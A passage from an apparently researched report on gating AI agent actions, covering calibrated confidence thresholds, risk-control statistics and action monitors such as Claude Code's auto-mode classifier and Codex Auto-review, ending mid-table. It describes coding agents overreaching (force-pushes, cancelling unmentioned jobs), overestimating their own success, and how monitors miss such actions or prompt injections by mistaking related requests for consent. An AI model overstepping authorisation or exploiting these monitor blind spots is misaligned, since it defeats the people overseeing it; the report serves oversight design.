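A score is *calibrated* if outputs that score 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other score. As Lin and colleagues point out, a calibrated score can still be useless. If an agent is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would release either all the outputs or none.

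DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured calibration and thresholds in eight models. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with a statistic showing how reliable a simple prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half its cases to a person, and treated this as the model's built-in threshold.

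| Model | Built-in threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The last column applies the cost formula in reverse. At the shop, an error costs as much as 25 reviews, so six of the models would release too readily. The other two would hold most cases even if they were certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold, since GPT-5-mini is larger than GPT-5-nano but had a much lower one. The researchers got these figures by fitting straight lines to uneven data, so differences of a few points mean little.

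The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the statistic and comparing the model's new hold rate with its earlier ones. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

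Giving a model the costs of errors and reviews helped most when it also used extended reasoning. When an error cost four times as much as a review, Qwen3.5-9B made the cheaper choice in 62% of cases without the cost information, 64% with it, and 79% with both the cost information and extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 87% with the same two changes.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the statistic and calculated the expected cost. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on film ratings, which the training had left out. But without the statistic, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the same four-to-one cost ratio, it then chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training taught it the arithmetic but not how to estimate its chance of being right, and real tasks seldom come with that number.

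Coding agents have to estimate for themselves the chance that their output is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In the table, AUROC measures how well the estimates separated successes from failures, and random guessing would score 0.5.

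| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is the easier problem to fix. Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment fitted to known outcomes, cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, so they are no better at separating good patches from bad ones. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the adjusted scores would be close to the 35% average and few, if any, would reach 0.96, so a gate with that threshold would release almost nothing.

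Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, raised the AUROC for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Agreement between models was a poor guide to correctness. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Newer models solve more of these tasks, which would narrow the gap between estimated and actual success but wouldn't necessarily make the estimates better at ranking successes above failures.

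Scores for single steps are also hard to combine into a score for a whole task. If a task has 20 steps that each succeed 96% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, all 20 succeed only 44% of the time. Multiplying the step scores works only if the failures are unrelated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so the product is 1/4. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.

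*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training agents to estimate, at each step, whether the whole task will succeed. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Agents were also overconfident late in long tasks, which didn't show up when the researchers averaged over all steps. For a release gate, the accuracy of the confidence score matters most just before an irreversible action such as a payment, because a low score afterwards comes too late to stop it.

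### Testing a threshold on the answers it would release

A score doesn't have to be a true probability if someone measures how often the outputs above the threshold are wrong. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) does this for a workflow with two models. A generator proposes an answer, and a verifier gives it a score from 0 to 1 along with comments. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer and tries again. A release rule sets a threshold and a limit on the number of rounds. For example, it might release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 within four rounds, and otherwise give the task to an expert.

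The method has six steps:

1. The organisation lists its candidate rules, sets an error limit for released answers, such as 5%, and decides how much risk of choosing a rule that breaks the limit it will accept, such as 10%.
2. For each pilot task, software picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
3. If an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is right. If none passes, the task still counts when estimating the release rate.
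4. After a fixed number of expert judgements, an exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if a rule's true error rate were at the limit.
5. A correction demands stronger evidence because there are many rules.
6. The organisation adopts the approved rule with the highest estimated release rate. If no rule passes, experts handle every task.

Experts judge only answers that a rule would release, so their judgements directly measure the error rate among released answers. If an answer passes in round three, the judgement counts for every rule with the same threshold and a limit of at least three rounds, but not for rules with other thresholds, which might have released a different answer.

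Suppose experts find 1 error among 100 answers that a rule would release. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of finding no more than one error would be:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037

This probability is the test's p-value. For a single rule, 0.037 is below the accepted risk of 10%. But if 30 rules all had a true error rate of 5% and their tests were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least one would have a p-value this low by chance.

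Cho and Sun use a version of Holm's method, which divides the 10% among the rules and passes each approved rule's share to the rules not yet approved. Three thresholds and up to ten rounds make 30 rules. Each of the three rules that allow all ten rounds gets a ninth of the 10%, so a p-value of 0.011 or less guarantees approval. One error in 128 gives a p-value that low, but one in 100 does not.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. This avoids dividing the risk, so each test can use the full 10%, and a p-value of 0.037 would be enough. The drawback is that the search can miss a later threshold that would have passed.

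### How a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

If the outputs are fixed, a stricter threshold never releases anything that a looser one would hold. If the generator can revise its answers, a stricter threshold may release a different answer to the same task. Cho and Sun construct an example with three tasks. For each task, the generator's first answer is right, its second is wrong and its third is right, and the verifier's scores determine which answer is released.

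| Threshold | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Round 1, right | Round 2, wrong | Round 3, right | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | Round 2, wrong | Round 2, wrong | Round 3, right | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | Round 3, right | Round 3, right | Round 3, right | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 blocks the right answer to task 1, and the wrong answer that replaces it passes. The release rate doesn't show this error, because every task gets an answer released at all three thresholds.

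The error rate can also rise without any revision if the verifier gives some wrong answers its highest scores. Suppose 1 of the 100 answers scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 is wrong, and 2 of the 20 scoring above 0.95 are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces released errors from 3 to 2, but raises the error rate among released outputs from 2.5% to 10%.

An organisation that finds one acceptable threshold therefore can't assume that every stricter one is acceptable too. It also can't safely pick the threshold that had the best results in a sample. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an earlier method, which selects its threshold from sample results, can exceed its error target in the wider population.

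### Results on financial questions

Cho and Sun tested their method on 8,495 questions about company reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest. A small model, gpt-5.4-mini, answered the questions, and a stronger one, gpt-6-luna, checked its answers. In the main pool of questions, revision raised the share of right answers from 54% after the first round to 89% after the tenth. Releasing every final answer would still have broken the 5% limit.

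The researchers repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert judgements and applied the chosen rules to 1,000 questions they had set aside. They also tried simple heuristics that use no expert judgements and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Method | Expert judgements | Released | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
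| Cho and Sun | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | None | 1.30% | 0% |
| Five scores of 1.00 in a row | None | 0.10% | 0% |

The method's release rates are averages of mostly all-or-nothing results. With 1,000 judgements, it approved a rule in only 3 of the 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29. That rule releases the first answer to score 1.00 within ten rounds, and it released answers to 250 of the 1,000 questions, with 3 errors. The extra judgements made approval more likely but didn't increase the number of answers the approved rule released.

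Anyone could have adopted that rule without the method, but the evidence that it was safe came from the expert judgements. The scores alone couldn't provide that evidence, because requiring 0.95 five times in a row sounds cautious and still broke the limit. The evidence accumulated slowly because the pilot divided its tasks among three thresholds, and far fewer answers passed at 1.00 than at the other two. Normally, at most about 130 of the first 1,000 judgements would concern answers released at 1.00. With that many, two errors are enough to prevent approval.

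The closer a rule's error rate is to the limit, the more judgements are needed to approve it, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the gap. In simulations, a gap of 5 percentage points took 600 judgements and a gap of 1 point took 16,300. On a harder set of financial questions, the 1.00 rule had an error rate of 1.48%, but 800 judgements were never enough to approve it under a 5% limit. Under a 10% limit, they were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions. A low release rate can therefore mean either that the agent is poor or that too few judgements have been collected.

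If a judgement costs as much as a review, the gate recovers the cost of 5,000 judgements after about 20,000 tasks, since it saves one review in four. The cost is lower if the pilot uses real work that experts would have reviewed anyway. An organisation could also try a further automatic check before sending the other three quarters of tasks to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends a model's uncertain verdicts through a second kind of evaluation, which lets it accept more verdicts than one evaluation alone would. The observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

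No financial experts took part in the case study. Cho and Sun graded the answers using the benchmark's reference answers, an improved automatic grader and an AI-assisted review, with a researcher settling unclear cases. The review changed the verdict on 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right, so the results depend heavily on it. The researchers also removed 377 questions with no reliable answer, which a company couldn't do with its customers' questions.

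### What an average leaves out

The error limit applies to all released outputs together. Suppose the shop's gate releases 900 routine refunds, of which 9 are wrong, and 100 refunds for damaged goods, of which 30 are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9%, which is within a 5% limit. But at $50 per error, errors in the damaged-goods refunds cost the shop an average of $15 per refund, compared with $2 for a review. Using the cost formula, the shop would hold all 100 for review if their scores were accurate. A method that picks the approved rule with the highest release rate may well release them.

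Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a threshold guaranteed only on average exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups, such as hard questions on one subject, shifted. They instead set a threshold for each group and corrected for the number of groups. On one multiple-choice benchmark, two models then had no violations in 500 trials, but their release rates were 22 to 37 percentage points lower. A group with few labelled examples can't pass the method's test, even if it contains no errors.

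An error count also treats a refund that is $1 too high the same as an $80 loss. The shop can allow for severity by calculating a separate threshold for each refund amount. If a wrong refund costs its full value and a review costs $2, a $10 refund needs a score of 0.80, a $50 refund 0.96 and an $80 refund 0.975. A guarantee can also account for severity, as long as the loss has a maximum. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* limits the average of a loss between 0 and 1, so a record with a single wrong field can count for less than a record that is entirely wrong. The shop could score each error as a share of its largest permitted refund.

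### When later tasks differ from the pilot

These guarantees also assume that later tasks resemble the pilot tasks and that the models stay the same. A change to the prompt can undermine a guarantee, although Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating afterwards could restore it. Teams can easily notice a prompt edit and test again, but they may find it harder to notice and test for a change in what customers ask for.

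In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on several kinds of change, including new subjects, different proportions of each answer, and questions whose correct option was missing. Their best-performing score exceeded the 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A simpler score, the probability of the model's preferred option, exceeded it in 5 to 15. The choice of score mattered even though both had passed the same kind of statistical test beforehand. The researchers state that no guarantee is possible for changes the calibration data didn't include.

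A harness can detect some changes without knowing which outputs are wrong. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of recent predictions with the usual mix and detected 95–99% of changes in how common each answer was. Methods based on confidence missed these changes. If claims for lost parcels normally make up 5% of the shop's refunds and suddenly reach 30%, the harness could pause automatic release. Comparing mixes wouldn't help if the carrier changed what "lost" meant but the mix stayed the same. The shop would need its random checks of released refunds to detect that change.

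A threshold can also change as evidence arrives. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that updates its risk estimate continuously and doesn't require future tasks to match past ones. It makes other assumptions, such as a limit on how far the risk can drift before the method resets. A sudden change, like a new model behind the agent, could easily push the risk past that limit.

### Costs that nobody can estimate

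DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat the costs of errors and reviews as known and fixed. For ordinary errors, a rough figure is good enough. If the shop assumes that a wrong refund costs $50 and the true figure is $100, its threshold should be 0.98 instead of 0.96. Releasing refunds that score between 0.96 and 0.98 then costs, on average, at most $2 more per refund than reviewing them.

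For rare disasters, the formula gives thresholds too high for anyone to check. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.9996, and confirming that accuracy would take about 7,500 checks without an error. If an error costs $5 million, the threshold is 0.9999996. Whether the true cost is $1 million or $50 million changes the threshold only in the sixth decimal place or beyond, which is too small a difference for any test to detect.

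A score that high may also be unreliable. Patches that Gemini 3 Pro rated close to 100% were correct only about 20% of the time in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. The shop should therefore keep holding any action that could ruin the business for human review, whatever its score.

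## Releasing on a monitor's verdict

A confidence threshold releases outputs that are probably right. This can be the wrong test for an agent's actions, because a command can run correctly and still do more than the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, since users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. A *monitor* is a separate model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. It can also be given the user's request.

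The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented monitor in everyday use. Anthropic designed it around four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, misjudge the extent of an action's effects, follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for excess initiative and honest mistakes, because internal testing had produced examples of both. In March 2026, the company reported that it wasn't seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice.

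### Which actions the classifier reviews

The allowlist, the user's permission rules and the exemption for project edits settle most actions before they reach the classifier. The classifier reviews the shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project described earlier, as well as messages to other agents and edits to some protected project files, including the agent's own settings.

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent gets its instructions from the main agent instead of the user, so any action that follows those instructions would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instructions before the subagent starts, then each action, then the final report. If the classifier flags the report, the main agent still receives it, but with a security warning attached.

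### What the classifier reads

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except file reads and searches) and the project's CLAUDE.md file, where developers write standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool results.

Removing the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for its own action. An agent about to delete a branch might write that the branch is definitely its own, and the classifier might accept that. Removing the tool results keeps out prompt injections, which arrive through files and web pages. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look suspicious.

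When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of real overreaching actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier can lack facts it needs to judge an action. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of jobs or made it up. The repository checks described earlier fill some of these gaps with facts that, like the payment record in the refund example, don't depend on the agent's account.

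The online shop couldn't copy this design directly. In Claude Code, the person writing the messages is usually the person whose files are at risk, so a clear request can count as permission. But a customer who writes "please refund me $75" has no authority over the shop's money. The shop's monitor would need the refund policy and the carrier's records as well as the conversation.

### A quick filter and a slower check

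Each review begins with a fast filter. The model, instructed to err towards blocking, produces a single token (a short unit of text) that means block or allow. If the answer is allow, the action runs. If the answer is block, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the filter, so the program seldom needs the longer reasoning.

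Anthropic published error rates for both versions in March 2026, when the classifier ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model. The default is now Sonnet 5.

| Test set | Size | What the rate measures | Filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False holds | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

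The reasoning stage can only turn a block into a release, so it reduces false holds and adds misses. It released 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the filter had blocked, and 39 of the 982 leaks. Adding a rule to a laboratory's gate increases false holds and reduces misses.

The 17% is 9 actions out of 52, which is too few for a precise estimate. For a share p of n cases, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is:

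(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the share of overreaching actions the classifier misses. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the interval is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%. Estimating the miss rate for real overreach to within about 5 percentage points would take around 217 cases. These are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it.

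The interval accounts only for chance variation. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the filter, so the filter may do worse on new cases.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

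There may be nobody to ask during an unattended run. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached either limit. According to the current documentation, a blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so repeated blocks no longer stop the agent.

If false holds were independent and occurred in 0.4% of reviews, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three reviews. A run of three therefore almost always has a common cause. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't do, or the classifier may lack information about the user's systems, which Anthropic considers the usual explanation. Twenty false holds would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average, so the total matters mainly in very long sessions.

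The number of blocks doesn't show how many were justified. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-hold rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if the agent does nothing wrong. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out whether the blocks were justified.

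### Mistaking one approval for another

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. In one case, it recognised the danger of a force-push, which overwrites a repository's history, but accepted the user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

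The classifier missed a larger share of overreaching actions than of synthetic leaks, probably partly because an overeager agent is working on something the user did request, so the conversation usually contains words that resemble permission.

In other tasks too, a model can identify something correctly but misjudge whether it may act on it. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent that matches columns across medical datasets. The researchers ran the same cases with and without an earlier proposal that the agent was supposed to check. With the proposal visible, one model's agreement with the reference labels barely moved, from 86% to 87%, while its agreement on what to do next rose from 41% to 83%. A smaller model improved much less and tried to accept unsupported mappings more often. The researchers derived the reference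 answers from their own rules, so the figures measure consistency with those rules. Still, a test of whether a monitor recognises dangerous commands could easily miss its mistakes about consent.

Under Anthropic's current rules, a message counts as consent only if it names both the action and the detail that makes the action dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. If the user writes "don't push", that restriction applies until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that some condition has been met.

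The classifier still has to interpret the conversation to apply these rules. The program may also remove old messages to shorten a long session, and a restriction can disappear with them. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must always hold. Its August 2026 results don't include a new miss rate for real overreaching actions, so they don't show whether the consent problem has become less common.

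### The retest with Apollo Research

The August results do include an outside test. Over a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and shared some of those the classifier missed with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the repository facts mentioned above. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to.

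Anthropic reports that, in the separate set, the new version caught about half of the harmful actions the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and separate sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement on unseen cases is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But the totals don't show that the new version misses some actions the old one caught. Suppose the old version missed 12 of 100 harmful actions. The new version would catch half of those, leaving 6, but it would also miss 2% of the other 88, adding nearly 2. Almost a quarter of its misses would be actions that the old version had stopped.

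Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the test to find failures. The 7% also doesn't replace the 17%, which was measured on different actions. Anthropic doesn't report how false holds changed, and a classifier can reduce its misses just by blocking more actions.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists four questions monitor developers have to settle: when to step in, what counts as authorisation, where information may go, and how much the monitor should read. Timing is a problem because a harmful change to a deployment script does nothing until the script runs. Blocking the edit may interrupt harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. When an agent tries to commit or push a change that would leak secrets, auto mode's current rules block it, even if the commit or push wouldn't start the deployment.

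Auto mode became widespread during this period. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it generally available on 10 July. Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Non-interactive runs still started in Manual mode, as did sessions at organisations using the configuration for US health-privacy law.

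Making auto mode the default affects whether its error rates are acceptable. In March, Anthropic recommended it to people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. It now applies to those careful reviewers too, unless they switch it off. Anthropic defends the change with the experiment on 1,053 testers, in which most people approved the dangerous command. Some users still make exceptions. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure, and a manager at the health company Garner configured it not to approve messages to other people.

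### The same operation with and without permission

Consent errors are easier to study when the action stays the same. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios, each around a single operation such as a refund. Each scenario has two versions in which the operation is authorised and two in which it is not, for example because someone has revoked the permission. A monitor that always allows or always blocks therefore gets exactly half of the cases right. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186.

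The researchers tested eight monitors on 160 of the cases, half of them authorised. Only the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, which classifies harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 unauthorised operations. A refund contains nothing offensive or violent, so a content filter is unlikely to block it.

The perfect scores are encouraging, but each case set out the policy and the evidence of permission in writing. Auto mode's classifier often has to find consent in casual conversation, and Jing and colleagues didn't test it.

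They also ran three of the models on 1,215 requests from published access-control examples, where policy software determines the right answer, and calculated what would happen if two models had to approve each request.

| Monitor | Unauthorised requests approved, of 448 | Authorised requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
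| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Requiring both Qwen models to approve removed 260 of the smaller model's 261 wrongful approvals. But the larger model alone also made only one wrongful approval, and it approved 109 more authorised requests than the pair did, so replacing the smaller model was better than adding the larger one to it. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to the larger model removed that one wrongful approval but let through 171 fewer authorised requests. That might be worthwhile for large payments but would be hard to justify for $10 refunds.

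Some monitors looked safe only because they had failed. In one run, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with each decision, and none of the 80 unauthorised operations went through. The model refused 22 of them, and the software held the other 58 by default because it couldn't read the model's replies. 70 of the 80 authorised operations were also held, partly because of the same fault. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, that run let through 71 authorised operations and still no unauthorised ones. In repeated runs with the valid format, 0 to 6 unauthorised operations got through.

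Auto mode also denies an action when the classifier gives no usable verdict. It shows a different message in those cases, so the user can tell a failed check from a refusal. Anyone measuring a monitor's miss rate should likewise count failed checks separately from actual verdicts, because fixing the monitor's output format may reveal mistakes that the failures had hidden.

### Actions the agent never tried

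An ordinary test with an agent shows only how the gate handles the actions the agent happens to attempt. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate with actions that the task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow. In one task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The agent needs to read the notice, list the scheduled payments and change one of them. *Ajar* also proposes to the gate checking the account balance, reading a different file and changing the wrong payment.

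Sharma and colleagues weight these unneeded actions by harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. The gate's leakage is:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded actions allowed) / (total weight of unneeded actions proposed)

Suppose the only unneeded actions are a balance check, with a weight of 1, and a payment to an unknown account, with a weight of 27. A gate that allows only the balance check has a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%. One that allows only the payment has a leakage of about 96%, although each gate makes one mistake.

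The researchers tested five gates, including auto mode, on 97 tasks, and leakage varied widely. Two gates differed by less than 0.9 percentage points in leakage but by 37 points in task completion, and the agent completed more tasks with the gate that leaked less. A safer gate therefore wasn't necessarily less useful. Leakage also changed when the researchers used a different model to make the decisions or asked the same questions again, so a monitor's error rate should be estimated from repeated runs.

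### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. If it needs to do something outside those limits, it requests approval, and Auto-review sends the request to another agent instead of the user.

Auto-review receives broader input than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent usually receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also run read-only checks, but it doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. After 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the program interrupts the main agent's current turn. A user can approve a retry of one denied action, but Auto-review still checks it and can deny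 it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

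In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. It may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%, because people also approve dangerous actions.

OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions that the company created, and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions. These figures don't show that Auto-review is better, because the test cases were of different kinds and 9.7% is within the 9% to 30% interval for Anthropic's figure.

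Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products in July 2026 on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap seems to come from the agents, not the monitors. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03%, so Auto-review and the sandbox together reduced successful attempts by about 69%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

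Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a security guarantee or as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Research on AI control assumes that an agent may be trying to pass the gate, and uses a trusted monitor's suspicion score to choose which outputs people check.

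## Rules, confidence scores and monitors compared

Rules, confidence thresholds and monitors use different information, so they miss different faults and break in different ways.

| Question | Rules | Confidence threshold | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it look at? | Fields of the proposed action, and records in other systems | One number, from the agent or a verifier | The proposed action and part of the conversation |
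| Who can inspect its reasons? | Anyone who can read the rules | Nobody, because the number comes without reasons | Anyone can read its instructions and explanations, but an explanation may not match how the model decided |
| How do people measure its errors? | Test values around each limit, then a shadow run | Expert judgements of outputs above the threshold | Labelled harmful and ordinary actions, in repeated runs |
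| How does it usually fail? | No rule covers the fault, or a rule never fires | A wrong output gets a high score | It mistakes a related request for permission |
| What if the agent's model changes? | The rules still run, but the new model may make errors they don't cover | The same score may mean something different, so the threshold needs recalibrating | The monitor stays the same but has to judge different actions |

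A monitor's explanation is weaker evidence of why an output was held than a rule is. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) cautions that a model's explanations don't reliably reflect how it produced its output. When a rule holds a refund for exceeding $80, the amount is the only reason for the hold.

A monitor can also change without its owner noticing. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of decisions, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only trace was the field that showed which model had replied. Rules don't have this problem, even if a model helped write them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that uses a model once to turn a written airline policy into rules, then runs them with no further model calls. The rules still depend on which model writes them. One model produced 10 enforceable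 rules from the policy, and another produced 14.

Some systems combine all three gates. In *AgentTrust* (2026), actions that the rules don't decide go to a monitor, which gives a verdict and a confidence score. The monitor can make the outcome stricter only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the rules' verdict stands, so an action that the monitor flags with low confidence may still go ahead. This reduces false holds, but it is the wrong default for irreversible actions, which should be held when there is doubt.

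### A trial in radiology

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and a monitor on the same tasks. Six agents worked in a simulated hospital system with invented patients. They summarised who had been told about a finding, drafted the radiology section for a cancer treatment meeting, or updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan. Of the 48 scenarios, 43 had a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement.

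Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three configurations, for a total of 1,638 attempts. The first had only ordinary permission checks. The second added 11 rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report was current and belonged to the right patient and examination. The third kept those rules and added a monitor, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which checked whether the sources supported the agent's statements. It could flag a "possible" finding that the agent had reported as definite.

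A program scored the stored entries against a standard that three radiologists set. The main measure was the share of attempts with at least one high-severity error, meaning an error that could immediately affect a patient's care.

| Configuration | Attempts with a high-severity error | Without misleading document | With misleading document | Blocks | Justified blocks |
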